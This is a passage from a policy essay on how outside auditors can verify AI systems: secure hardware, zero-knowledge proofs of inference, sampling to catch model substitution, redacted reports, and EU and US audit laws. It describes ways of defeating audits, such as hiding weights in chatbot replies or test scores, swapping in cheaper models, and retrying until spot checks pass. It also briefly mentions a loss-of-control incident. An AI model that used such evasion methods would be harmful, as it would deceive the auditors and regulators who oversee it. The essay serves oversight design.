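The size limit works because weights are very large. If a model takes up 1 terabyte and the interface allows 10 megabytes of output a day, copying the weights would take about 270 years. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic limits uploads from its systems for this reason. They worry about the company's ordinary service, which has to send out so much text that an attacker could disguise pieces of the weights as chatbot replies. They propose checking replies against the random seed the model used, which would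 expose words the model was very unlikely to have generated. A tight limit is more practical for an auditor's account, which needs far less output than a public service.

A limit on how much data can leave the developer's machines is harder to meet in white-box work, because activations take up far more space than text. If a layer produces 8,000 activations per token, each stored in two bytes, its activations for 1,000 tokens fill 16 megabytes, while the text itself fills about 4 kilobytes. It would be better to run the auditor's analysis on the developer's machines and send out only the findings.

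A size limit also does not stop distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review the pattern of an evaluator's queries to detect distillation, but this would also show developers what the evaluator is testing for. A separate security team could partly solve this problem by holding the query logs and keeping them from the people who build the model.

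I have found no good published figures for the cost of such an interface.

 The main running cost is the computing that the auditor's commands use.

### Code that runs where neither side can see it

Sometimes both sides have something to hide. The vendor of a hiring filter may not want to hand over its software, and the auditor may not want to reveal the 1,000 pairs of applications in the test. They could then proceed as follows:

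1. They agree on the form of the result, such as the number of pairs in which the two scores differ.
2. The vendor sends the filter, and the auditor sends the test, in encrypted form to a computer that neither of them controls.
3. The computer decrypts both and runs the test.
4. It releases the agreed result and deletes everything else.

This is an example of structured transparency, which lets people learn the answer to a question without seeing the underlying data. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) proposes using it in AI testing, along with public replays of the tests.

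Both sides have to trust whoever runs the computer. A neutral firm could run it for a fee, or secure hardware could take the firm's place, though computation would be slower, as described below.

The result can still leak secrets. A dishonest auditor could write code that returns pieces of the weights disguised as test scores, so the agreed form of the result should contain as little information as possible. A thousand yes-or-no answers reveal at most 1,000 bits, while a 1-terabyte model contains 8 trillion. Even one bit can matter, for instance if it shows whether a developer trained its model on stolen data.

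The method suits tests that the auditor has already designed. It is much worse for exploring, because nobody can look at the inputs that caused a surprising result.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It can also prove to an outsider which program it is running, a process called attestation:

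1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. The chip loads the program into protected memory and calculates its hash.
3. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so that the operator cannot reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number together.
5. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.
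6. If they match, the auditor sends the test in encrypted form.

The hash has to cover the weights as well as the program. Otherwise the operator could load a different model into the approved software.

Secure hardware adds little computing overhead. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that Nvidia's H100 chips processed 4 to 8 per cent fewer tokens per second, with smaller losses for larger workloads. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1 to 3 per cent on the newer B200, but 30 to 40 per cent with standard software not adjusted for the purpose. They work for Confidential.ai, so they have some interest in a low figure. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a delay that users would notice and advises measuring each model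 separately. Even the worst of these figures is small compared with the overhead of a cryptographic proof.

Developers have their own reasons to adopt the technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes using it to keep customers' data readable only on servers verified as trustworthy, and to protect the company's model weights.

The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer's word. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that this includes trusting the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. Song adds that the method ties an audit to particular chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the H100's attestation is not claimed to withstand sophisticated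 physical attacks. This matters because the developer or its cloud provider has physical possession of the chips. Secure hardware therefore protects well against a curious employee or a moderately dishonest company, but less well against a government willing to take chips apart.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement is that a particular model produced a particular answer:

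1. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them.
2. The model answers a request.
3. The developer's software generates a proof that the committed model produced that answer to that request.
4. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and a checker can verify a matrix multiplication with less work than repeating it. Suppose a developer says that *A* times *B* equals *C*, and each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications of individual numbers. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about 50 million. If *C* is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ.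 Real proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind, which also work when the checker cannot see the model's weights.

These systems improved a lot in 2026. In January, Brundage and colleagues considered such proofs too expensive for the largest models. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presented a rival system in the same month and compared the two:

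| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one chip | About 111 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | About 19 megabytes | About 140 megabytes for 4,096 tokens |
| What a proof covers by default | One token | The whole reply |
| Does it hide the weights? | Yes | No |

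Generating a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same text, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to process a prompt. The two systems ran on different chips, so their speeds are only roughly comparable. Companies are unlikely to generate proofs for every reply, but an auditor could afford them for a sample. At Sable's price, proofs for 1,000 replies of 4,096 tokens each would cost $64.

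Each of Sable's proofs leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the whole model. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but it does not check how the model randomly chose between possible words, and it accepts replies that the provider has cut short.

Both systems' proofs also apply to a slightly altered version of the model. Ordinary AI chips round their calculations, and the result can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both systems convert the model to whole numbers. Sable's version gives a different most likely next token from the original at 13.7 per cent of positions. FlashProve's does so at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. The proof therefore covers the product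 customers use only if they also get the whole-number version.

Spot checks take less computation than full proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to a record of the whole calculation and the checker inspects a few randomly chosen paths through it. The protocol took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a calculation by a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas an older full-proof system needed 388 seconds to prove one. But each check reveals some of the weights, so the protocol would suit an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement better than the public.

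Song's design combines spot checks with zero knowledge and leaves the original model unchanged. If a share σ of the calculation is bad, *k* random checks catch at least one bad piece with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. When 10 per cent is bad, 100 checks catch it with probability 99.997 per cent. A provider that can secretly try again many times will eventually pass by luck, so Song requires 2,073 checks to rule out cheating on 10 per cent of the calculation. The default of 315 checks only catches providers that falsify at least half of it.

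Proofs about training are further from being practical. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates that proving a 512-token piece of training for a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 131 seconds. At that speed, proving all of a trillion-token training run would take one chip about 8,000 years, so auditors would have to rely on samples here too.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

A company could give auditors its best model and customers a cheaper one. Song lists many ways to do this, including switching to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely, ignoring earlier parts of a long conversation and reusing old answers. Each saves money, and customers can't detect it from the text alone if it happens rarely. It can also happen without fraud, for example if an engineer turns on a cheaper setting during a busy week without thinking of the audit.

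Tang complains that outsiders currently cannot confirm that the system being tested is the one they use, and contrasts this with operating systems, where reproducible builds are now the norm. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source code and check that the result has the same hash as the product. Repeating a frontier model's training would be far too expensive, so a model's hash can show which weights a company is using but not where they came from.

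An auditor could link the tested model to the product in four steps:

1. The developer commits to the weights, application code and settings.
2. The auditor confirms that the system under test matches the commitment.
3. The developer keeps a tamper-evident record of live requests and replies.
4. The auditor picks replies at random from that record and checks that the committed system produced them.

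The auditor must choose which replies to check after the developer has recorded them. If the developer knew the choice in advance, it could use the approved model for those replies alone. If it diverts 5 per cent of requests to a cheaper model, 100 random checks have a 99.4 per cent chance of catching at least one diversion. Catching rarer diversions takes many more checks.

Secure hardware is probably the best option for the last step at present, since it adds little overhead and can cover the whole application. A zero-knowledge proof covers only the model, so it would not reveal that the medical planning tool had started to request 100 drafts instead of one. The auditor could also rerun the chosen requests on the developer's machines. Song objects that this requires the weights, the full conversation and the random seed, which customers never have, but a law could entitle an auditor to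 use all three. Rounding may make the rerun differ slightly from the original reply. The auditor therefore has to allow some difference, so a small change to the model could go undetected.

These checks cannot find a model that the developer never declared, because every reply to customers could still match the commitment. Someone has to inspect the company to find that model.

### The RUSI framework and the case for human inspectors

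Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They drew on three workshops in late 2025 and the views of 39 experts. The report sorts the security risks of outside access into seven categories: model theft, reconstruction of a model from knowledge of how the developer built it, tampering, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the audit. It treats weaponisation, the use of a model to do real-world harm, as a possible result of these risks.

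The report then rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. Seven of the eight kinds of access have at least one high rating:

| Kind of access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Querying the model | Jailbreaks |
| Reading the model's internals | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | Tampering, jailbreaks, weaponisation, continued access |
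| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and software | Continued access |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, continued access |

The report matches each risk with technical, procedural and contractual controls. For model theft, these include secure hardware, a record of every session and a duty to destroy data afterwards. It also calls for shared terms for levels of access, common standards for granting and withdrawing access, and regular revisions as companies share information about incidents.

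This useful checklist rightly treats an old password as a serious danger. But the ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and they cover only private evaluators of closed models, not government regulators. They also don't account for what an audit loses when a developer restricts access, and the report does not try to define sufficient access. A company could cite a high rating to refuse almost any request. It would be safer for a law to settle what auditors may see, and to use the RUSI framework only to decide how to protect it. The report also makes the developer responsible for every technical control, so an auditor would need a way to object when a security measure prevents the audit from working.

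AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) puts much less weight on technology. It proposes that the US and China verify a slowdown in AI development through "whole-lab inspection", in reply to people who think verification must wait for better privacy-preserving tools. Each country's inspectors would work inside the other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the buildings, question staff, and read internal messages, code, work records and data on computing use, but could not change anything. The companies already collect most of this material for their own purposes. To find projects outside the known laboratories, inspectors would compare chip makers' sales records with the chips they could account for, and check satellite images and electricity use.

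The article concedes that the companies would become transparent to a rival country's auditors, but argues that governments can steal their secrets anyway, through bribed employees or cyberattacks. This argument seems too hasty, because theft is slow, risky and incomplete, while an inspector with read access to the code could learn most of it in weeks. The article also notes that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's nuclear warheads for more than two decades. But counting warheads reveals very little about how to build one, whereas an AI company's code and work records explain a good deal about how to build its models.

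The argument is stronger for inspections within one country. The inspectors would not work for a foreign rival, and courts could punish them for leaking secrets. Human inspectors can also find things that no current cryptographic method would reveal, such as an undeclared model or a manager who told staff to ignore a warning. A government that wants inspections has no good reason to delay them until cryptographic proofs improve.

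Secure hardware is still useful because inspectors can't personally check which model answered each of a million requests, and they are also a security risk themselves. It makes sense to use people for open-ended investigation and secure hardware for repetitive checks, and to keep the weights out of everyone's reach. Proofs may replace some of the hardware checks as they come to require less computation, especially between parties that do not trust the same chip manufacturer.

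### A full report and a public one

An inspection report can reveal a company's secrets even if the inspection itself was perfectly secure. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and giving everyone else a summary or a redacted copy. They also recommend letting companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

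The difficult part is deciding what to remove before publication. Companies and evaluators have already argued over this, and neither should make the final decision because both have a conflict of interest. A company may call an embarrassing fact a trade secret, and an evaluator who wants attention may publish a detail that helps attackers.

One fair procedure would be for the auditor to write both the full report and the public version. The company then has a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to propose further cuts, and must give a reason for each one. If the auditor disagrees, a reviewer who works for neither side reads the full report and decides within a few days. The reviewer could be an official or a private expert, but needs technical knowledge and permission to see the secrets. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the rest of the report should still appear on time, but the disputed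 passage should stay out until there is a decision, because publishing a secret can't be undone.

Different kinds of secrets need different rules. Patients' records should never appear in the public version. A way around a safeguard should stay secret until the developer has had time to fix it, with a deadline so that the company can't delay indefinitely. Trade secrets are the hardest case. If a secret training method caused a fault, the public version could state that the training method was the cause and how serious the fault is, without describing the method.

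The company should not be able to remove the auditor's conclusion, the scope of the audit, details of any access the auditor requested but did not get, or the number of cuts and the reason for each. For the hiring filter, the public version might hide the scoring formula but would have to state that the filter rejected qualified women more often than qualified men. The auditor should also state, as the investigators at OpenAI did, whether the cuts change a reader's impression.

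## What current and proposed laws require

Even a developer that could safely admit inspectors can refuse unless a law requires access, and few laws do. The EU has the most detailed rules, but they let the makers of most high-risk systems check their own products. California and New York mainly require frontier developers to publish information, while Illinois also requires annual outside audits. New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since 2023, long enough for researchers to study how employers responded.

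### Why most makers in the EU check themselves

The AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in two annexes. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Annex I covers products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts, where the AI system is the product itself or one of its safety components.

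The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who assesses each system. Within Annex III, only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body. Makers of systems in the other seven areas must assess their own systems through "internal control", which does not involve a notified body. The vendor of a hiring filter could also pay for an outside audit, but the audit would not replace the vendor's own assessment.

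Internal control has three steps, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces from the Act:

1. The maker verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies.
3. It verifies that its design process, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

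The maker then signs a declaration, registers the system in an EU database and can start selling it. The vendor of the hiring filter would choose the tests, run them, interpret the results and decide whether the system complies. This arrangement scores 0 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence, or 1 if a second team in the company does the checking.

According to the Act's explanatory recitals, lawmakers limited outside assessment, at least at first, because the firms that certify products had little experience with the risks these AI systems pose. The Commission can extend it to the other seven areas without new legislation, but must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity to assess these systems. That capacity may be slow to develop, because a notified body has little reason to employ experts on hiring filters when no vendor needs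 its approval.

Outside assessment is not guaranteed for biometric systems either. A maker may choose internal control if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards, the technical standards that the EU accepts as a way to show compliance. If those standards do not exist and the Commission has not issued its own specifications, the maker has to go to a notified body. Finishing the standards will therefore reduce outside inspection. The maker can choose any notified body, unless the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution, in which case a public authority does the assessment.

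The medical planning tool would get more scrutiny if it counted as a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body anyway, because the same body would then check it against the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended this arrangement in July 2026. It confirmed that a product does not need outside assessment merely because it contains high-risk AI. But when a notified body does assess such a product, it must now also examine the maker's quality management system, which includes access to the maker's premises and periodic audits.

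### What inspectors and authorities may demand

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body starts with the technical documentation. It can also get full access to the training, validation and testing data where it needs them. It can ask the maker for more evidence or further tests, and must run its own if the maker's tests are unsatisfactory. It may examine the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means of checking compliance.

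A notified body that finds that a system fails its assessment has to refuse the certificate and explain why. If the training data caused the failure, the maker has to retrain the system before applying again. Refusal is a serious sanction because the maker cannot legally sell the system without passing the assessment.

For systems that makers assess themselves, market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police products on sale, provide the outside check. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives them full access to documentation and data sets, as far as their work requires. Another article of the Act lets them demand the system's automatic logs if the maker controls those logs. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests and checks have failed or proved insufficient.

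That order may suit a hiring filter, since data and a good test can reveal a difference in its results for men and women. It suits the medical planning tool less well, because the vendor may have seen no need to document the rule for choosing plans. If tests revealed the missing follow-up visits but not their cause, an authority would have a good case for seeing the code, so the order would probably delay the inspection but not prevent it.

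The time limits on records are a bigger problem. Makers must keep technical documentation for ten years, but logs for only six months unless the system's purpose or another law requires longer. If a fault goes unnoticed for a year, the logs for the first patients it affected may already have been deleted.

If an authority finds a violation, it can order the maker to fix the system or take it off the market. Breaking the high-risk rules can also lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. However, no rule obliges an authority to inspect every system, or any particular hiring filter.

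The Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, so that an old assessment doesn't cover a new product. For a system that continues to learn after sale, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Raising the number of treatment plans from 1 to 100 should count if the maker had not planned for it and it stops the tool from complying. But the maker is the first to decide whether the tool still complies. A maker with a notified body's certificate has to report any change that could affect compliance, while a maker that assesses itself has nobody to report such changes to.

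### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Systems that are high-risk because of their capabilities come under different rules. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its full powers to investigate and enforce on 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Under the Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider is obeying the AI Act, if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. A warning from the Act's scientific panel can prompt the second kind of evaluation.

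Article 92 mentions access through an API and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out much more. The Commission may demand:

- the model's weights and source code
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it
- every level of access that the company gives its own employees

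This comes close to the parity that Apollo Research wants for outside evaluators. The regulation also lets the Commission make a company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. That keeps the tests secret but makes it harder to notice if someone steals an evaluator's password.

The Commission can do the work itself or appoint independent experts. When judging their independence, it has to consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. It can still appoint experts who have had such contracts, which helps because few people have tested frontier models without one. The company can object to an expert, but the Commission makes the choice.

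In urgent cases, the Commission can respond to a bad result by keeping the model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but must first give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

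On paper, the European Commission can get more access to a frontier model than a notified body can easily get to a biometric system. But the EU AI Act allows the Commission to inspect models without requiring it to, so a model might never be evaluated. Article 92 also does not require the Commission to publish its findings. The Act's rules apply mainly to models placed on the EU market, so they may not cover a frontier model that its developer uses only in-house.

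The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to a routine duty. Companies that sign it agree to have independent outsiders test their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show another way that they comply with the AI Act.

### Later dates for the high-risk duties

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said the main reasons were that the technical standards were late and that member states were late in setting up supervisory authorities.

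Both obstacles are real, since a maker can hardly show that it meets a standard that hasn't been written, and a notified body cannot start work until a government has approved it. But for some products the delay will last beyond the new dates. A vendor that lawfully sells a hiring filter in November 2027 can generally keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements until it makes a significant change to that design. That gives vendors a reason to release products just before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor.

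### What American states require

California was the first US state to regulate frontier developers specifically. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law he signed a year later as a pared-down successor. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

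These large developers have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so the law does at least cover models that no customer has used. But according to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. It requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

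California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe its use of outside assessors but does not require it to use any. The developer is legally bound by the promises in its published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Violations are hard to find, however, because no outsider has a right to inspect the developer's compliance.

Developers also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, which is promoting a bill to strengthen SB 53, writes in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that it is unclear whether that attack, or any other incident in the past year, met the threshold for reporting. The threshold is too high if it excludes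 the best-known AI incident of 2026.

The fullest study of SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. It defends the law as a way to gather evidence, arguing that AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule may lock in a bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies a role in verifying it. *Trust but Verify* says that SB 53 should not be the final policy, and that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. Since working on the study, one author has joined the state office that receives SB 53 reports and another has joined Anthropic.

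The case for collecting evidence first is reasonable, but companies produce most of the evidence that the state collects under SB 53. The state can compare companies' frameworks and ask why they differ, but it cannot easily discover a test that a company ran and did not disclose, so the law currently relies much more on trust than on verification.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It broadly follows California's model and is also mainly a disclosure law. Developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. As a financial regulator, the department may be quicker than most to ask for supporting documents.

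Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by an advocacy group that commented on the bill's wording, reports that the law also sets rules on auditors' access, how long to keep the results and what to publish. This is the clearest requirement for outside inspection that any state has imposed on frontier developers. Its value will depend partly on what the auditors check. If they mainly check whether a company follows its own framework, a company with a vague framework will find it easy to pass.

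Other states are preparing for audits that they do not yet require. Connecticut has chosen a pilot. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and to recommend a bill, which legislators may consider in early 2027. California passed two laws in 2026. SB 813 covers standards for IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering AI audits. According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, the register does not have to be fully running until January 2029, and no models are being audited under either law yet.

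### Bills that would go further

Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1) on 7 December 2026. The bill may change a good deal before it becomes law, if it ever does. It would address the most obvious omission in SB 53 by having the state assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers, so the companies would no longer choose their own inspectors. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally as well as before releasing it.

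The bill would also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour if lives are at imminent risk. It would cover the kind of loss of control seen in the summer of 2026. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or require a company to disclose information about it. In July 2026, such a rule might have given the state power to intervene in the Hugging Face attack while it was still under way, but only if OpenAI had noticed it. Embedded evaluators with access to the monitoring records might have noticed it sooner.

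In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses it but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems. Mowshowitz notes that the bill would lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. The strictest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Spending is probably a better test than SB 53's revenue threshold, because a new company can train a dangerous model long before it earns much.

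Congress has not passed any comparable law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act has support from both parties. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that it would make the largest AI companies submit their models to independent audits, and that OpenAI supported parts of it. Transformer reports that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
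- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.

The FRONTIER Act's audit duty is incomplete because the Act sets no standard for what companies must promise. An auditor could confirm that a company had kept every promise and still have no legal basis for objecting that the promises were too weak. The MONITOR Act is stronger on this point, since a company cannot release its model until it satisfies the government. But approval before release does little about a model that the company keeps internal. Embedded evaluators could examine such a model.

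None of the three would override stronger state laws, but another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, might. It would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced the draft, but it could conflict with parts of California's plans.

The table below compares the main rules. Only the Illinois rules and the EU's notified-body procedure currently provide for routine outside inspection, and the EU's high-risk duties do not apply yet.

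| Rule and systems | Who inspects | What they may see | Who chooses and pays | What the public learns, and what can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: hiring, credit and most other Annex III uses, from December 2027 | The maker; national authorities may check later | For authorities, documents, data and logs, with source code as a last resort | The maker does the work at its own cost | An entry in a database; orders to fix or withdraw the system, and fines |
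| EU: some biometric systems and regulated products, from December 2027 and August 2028 | Usually a notified body | Documents, data and premises, with model parameters as a last resort | The maker | The outcome of the assessment; no certificate and no sale |
| EU: general-purpose models, since August 2026 | The Commission or its experts | Anything up to full employee access, and sometimes more | The Commission chooses | No automatic publication; fines or removal from the market |
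| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: frontier models | Nobody as a matter of routine | Mainly what the developer reports | No inspector to choose | Safety frameworks; penalties for violations |
| Illinois's SB 315: frontier models | An independent auditor, every year | Access under rules in the Act | The developer arranges the audit | Audit results, under rules in the Act |
| California's AB 1, proposed: frontier models | Embedded evaluators at large developers | Work inside the company | The state assigns them | Frameworks, as now; emergency orders and penalties |

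### How New York City's audit law worked

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

Under Local Law 144, the employer or the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, who must not have helped develop or use the tool. The auditor's main job is to calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a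 ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested whether a job applicant could find the documents the law requires. They had 155 students examine 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3 per cent).

The 95 per cent of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Each employer initially decides whether its tool is covered, and does not have to tell anyone if it decides the tool is not. The 18 published audits would mean that nearly half of the covered employers had complied if 10 per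 cent of the 391 used covered tools, but only about 9 per cent if 50 per cent used them. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth, a problem that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been mostly fair, but an employer that received a bad result could stop using the tool, or decide that the law had never covered it, and publish nothing. If 40 employers commissioned audits and the 20 with bad results published nothing, the public would see only the 20 good results.

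*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When state auditors called the city's information line with test complaints about automated employment decision tools, staff misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

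Relying on complaints was especially unsuitable here because an applicant who receives no notice usually does not know that software rejected them, and so lacks the evidence needed to complain. The low number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how many employers obeyed.

The law's main weakness was enforcement, not the size of its fines. The city can charge up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation. A year of illegal use could therefore cost an employer more than $500,000. But if the city caught only one offender in 100, the expected cost would be about $5,500, quite possibly less than the price of an audit. Checking a few hundred job advertisements a year would deter employers more than tripling the fine.

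The 2024 study covers only the early period of one city's law on one kind of tool, so it is poor evidence about whether bias audits work when employers carry them out. It is much better evidence that an audit requirement can fail before any audit takes place if companies decide for themselves whether it applies and the regulator does not check.

Frontier developers are less likely to escape in this way. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so Illinois could list them and ask each one for its audit. The EU's rules on hiring systems are easier to escape, because thousands of firms may sell or use such systems. The AI Act also lets a maker decide that a system in one of the Annex III areas is not high-risk. But unlike a New York employer, the maker must document that decision before selling the system, record it in the EU database, and show its reasoning to an authority on request.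 The Omnibus simplified the database entry but kept the duty to register, so authorities can start by checking the database.

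## The case against having governments carry out the inspections

New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law makes it tempting to keep officials away from AI inspections altogether, as Trestman would. A full argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Agencies take longer to build than models take to change.
2. Agencies cannot match the pay, computing power and hiring speed that the work needs.
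3. Political leaders can bend an agency's findings or stop its work.
4. Governments buy and use AI themselves, and tend to exempt their police and armed forces.
5. Other countries may not accept one government's inspectors.

Much of this case appears in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ball had contributed to the Trump administration's AI strategy as a White House staffer, and he was about to join OpenAI, which any inspection law would cover. He presents the essay as his own view. His new job is a good reason to check his facts, and other reports confirm most of the events he describes.

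### A testing centre with three names

The US government's main AI testers work at a small centre inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the Trump administration was renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and wanted more attention to AI's commercial potential. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. The office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

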